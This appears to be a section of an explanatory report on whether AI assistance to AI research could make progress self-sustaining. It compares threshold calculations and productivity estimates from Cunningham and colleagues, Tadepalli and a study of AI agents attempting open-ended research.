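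### Could progress sustain itself?

AI assistance could have a much larger effect if each improvement in AI made the next one come faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong this feedback would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and their condition is

$$r \times g \times 6.5 > 1$$

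Here *r* is the returns to research, which they take to be 1, and *g* is the proportional rise in research productivity from one more point on the index. The 6.5 is the number of points capability gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The condition holds if *g* is above 0.15, which means each point makes research about 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

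The estimate of the actual figure starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit from AI assistance. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If research productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised it by 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. At that rate, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, which eventually raises efficiency by a further 1.5×, then by 1.25×, and so on, with each round of feedback adding less progress than the last.

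The staff's answers are probably too high, and research also depends on chips. The same calculation with other estimates gives much lower figures:

| Gain in people's productivity | Basis | Rise per point | Rise per point if research speed is the gain to the power 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | Redwood's guess | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 2× | Top of METR's survey range | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 2.5× | Kwa's estimate | 5.9% | 3.2% |
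| 4× | Anthropic staff | 9.1% | 4.9% |

These are all averages over 16 points, and the most recent points may have raised productivity more than the early ones. If productivity had doubled by the twelfth point and doubled again over the last four, each of those four would have raised it by 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining progress in the near future.

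The threshold could also be wrong, because it is based on returns of 1, which assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. If efficiency instead grows 10× a year, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's review, the returns rise to 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, so the staff's 9% would be enough. But if efficiency triples each year while research effort has been growing fivefold, because companies now run so many AI agents, the threshold is about 23%.

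The 6.5 figure is based on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling training compute. If the biggest algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, better algorithms could add fewer points when compute is fixed, which would raise the threshold. Also, the staff's 4× figure refers to Mythos Preview, while the 16 points come from the index score for Opus 4.8.

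The effect can also be estimated without staff surveys. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates implying that one more point is worth about as much as running 15–30% more AI researchers. If a company spends a fifth of its research budget on running AI researchers, each point adds only about 3–6% to research effort. For a point to add 15%, the company would have to spend at least half of that budget on them. This estimate relies on data from 2023, and the companies haven't disclosed what share they spend on AI researchers.

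### More AI researchers or more capable ones

Both calculations treat research effort as a single quantity, as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes efficiency, which is how much research AI can do per unit of compute on tasks it can already perform, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform at all.

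Greater efficiency works like hiring more AI researchers without buying more chips. If AI can do a share α of research tasks, and the number of human researchers stays the same, even an unlimited supply of AI labour can't speed up research by more than

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where σ is how readily work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is 0 and AI can do 60% of the tasks, the limit is 2.5×, the same as in the 100-hour project. Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 raises it to about 10×, because extra work on the automated tasks partly makes up for the shortage elsewhere.

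The gains from greater capability are also limited. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run the equivalent of 500 AI researchers. Even if AI could do every task, total research effort couldn't exceed that of 1,500 people. To keep accelerating, the company would need to run more AI researchers on the same chips and give them tasks they couldn't do before.

Tadepalli uses recent trends to estimate whether efficiency and capability are both improving fast enough for an explosion in AI progress. This requires the returns to research, measured separately for each, to be above 1. The estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45–2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60–8.22). Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations.

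This doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is currently too weak. They estimate how much AI has helped so far, whereas Tadepalli asks where the trends would lead if they continued. The feedback could be weak while AI does a small share of the work and become strong later.

The capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which is the time humans need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon, and calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. But METR's suite contains software and research tasks with clear measures of success. Choosing a worthwhile question, or noticing that an experiment doesn't answer it, may be harder for AI than a coding task of the same length.

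In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at open-ended research. But if the results aren't good enough to use, faster engineering mostly gives researchers more output to check.
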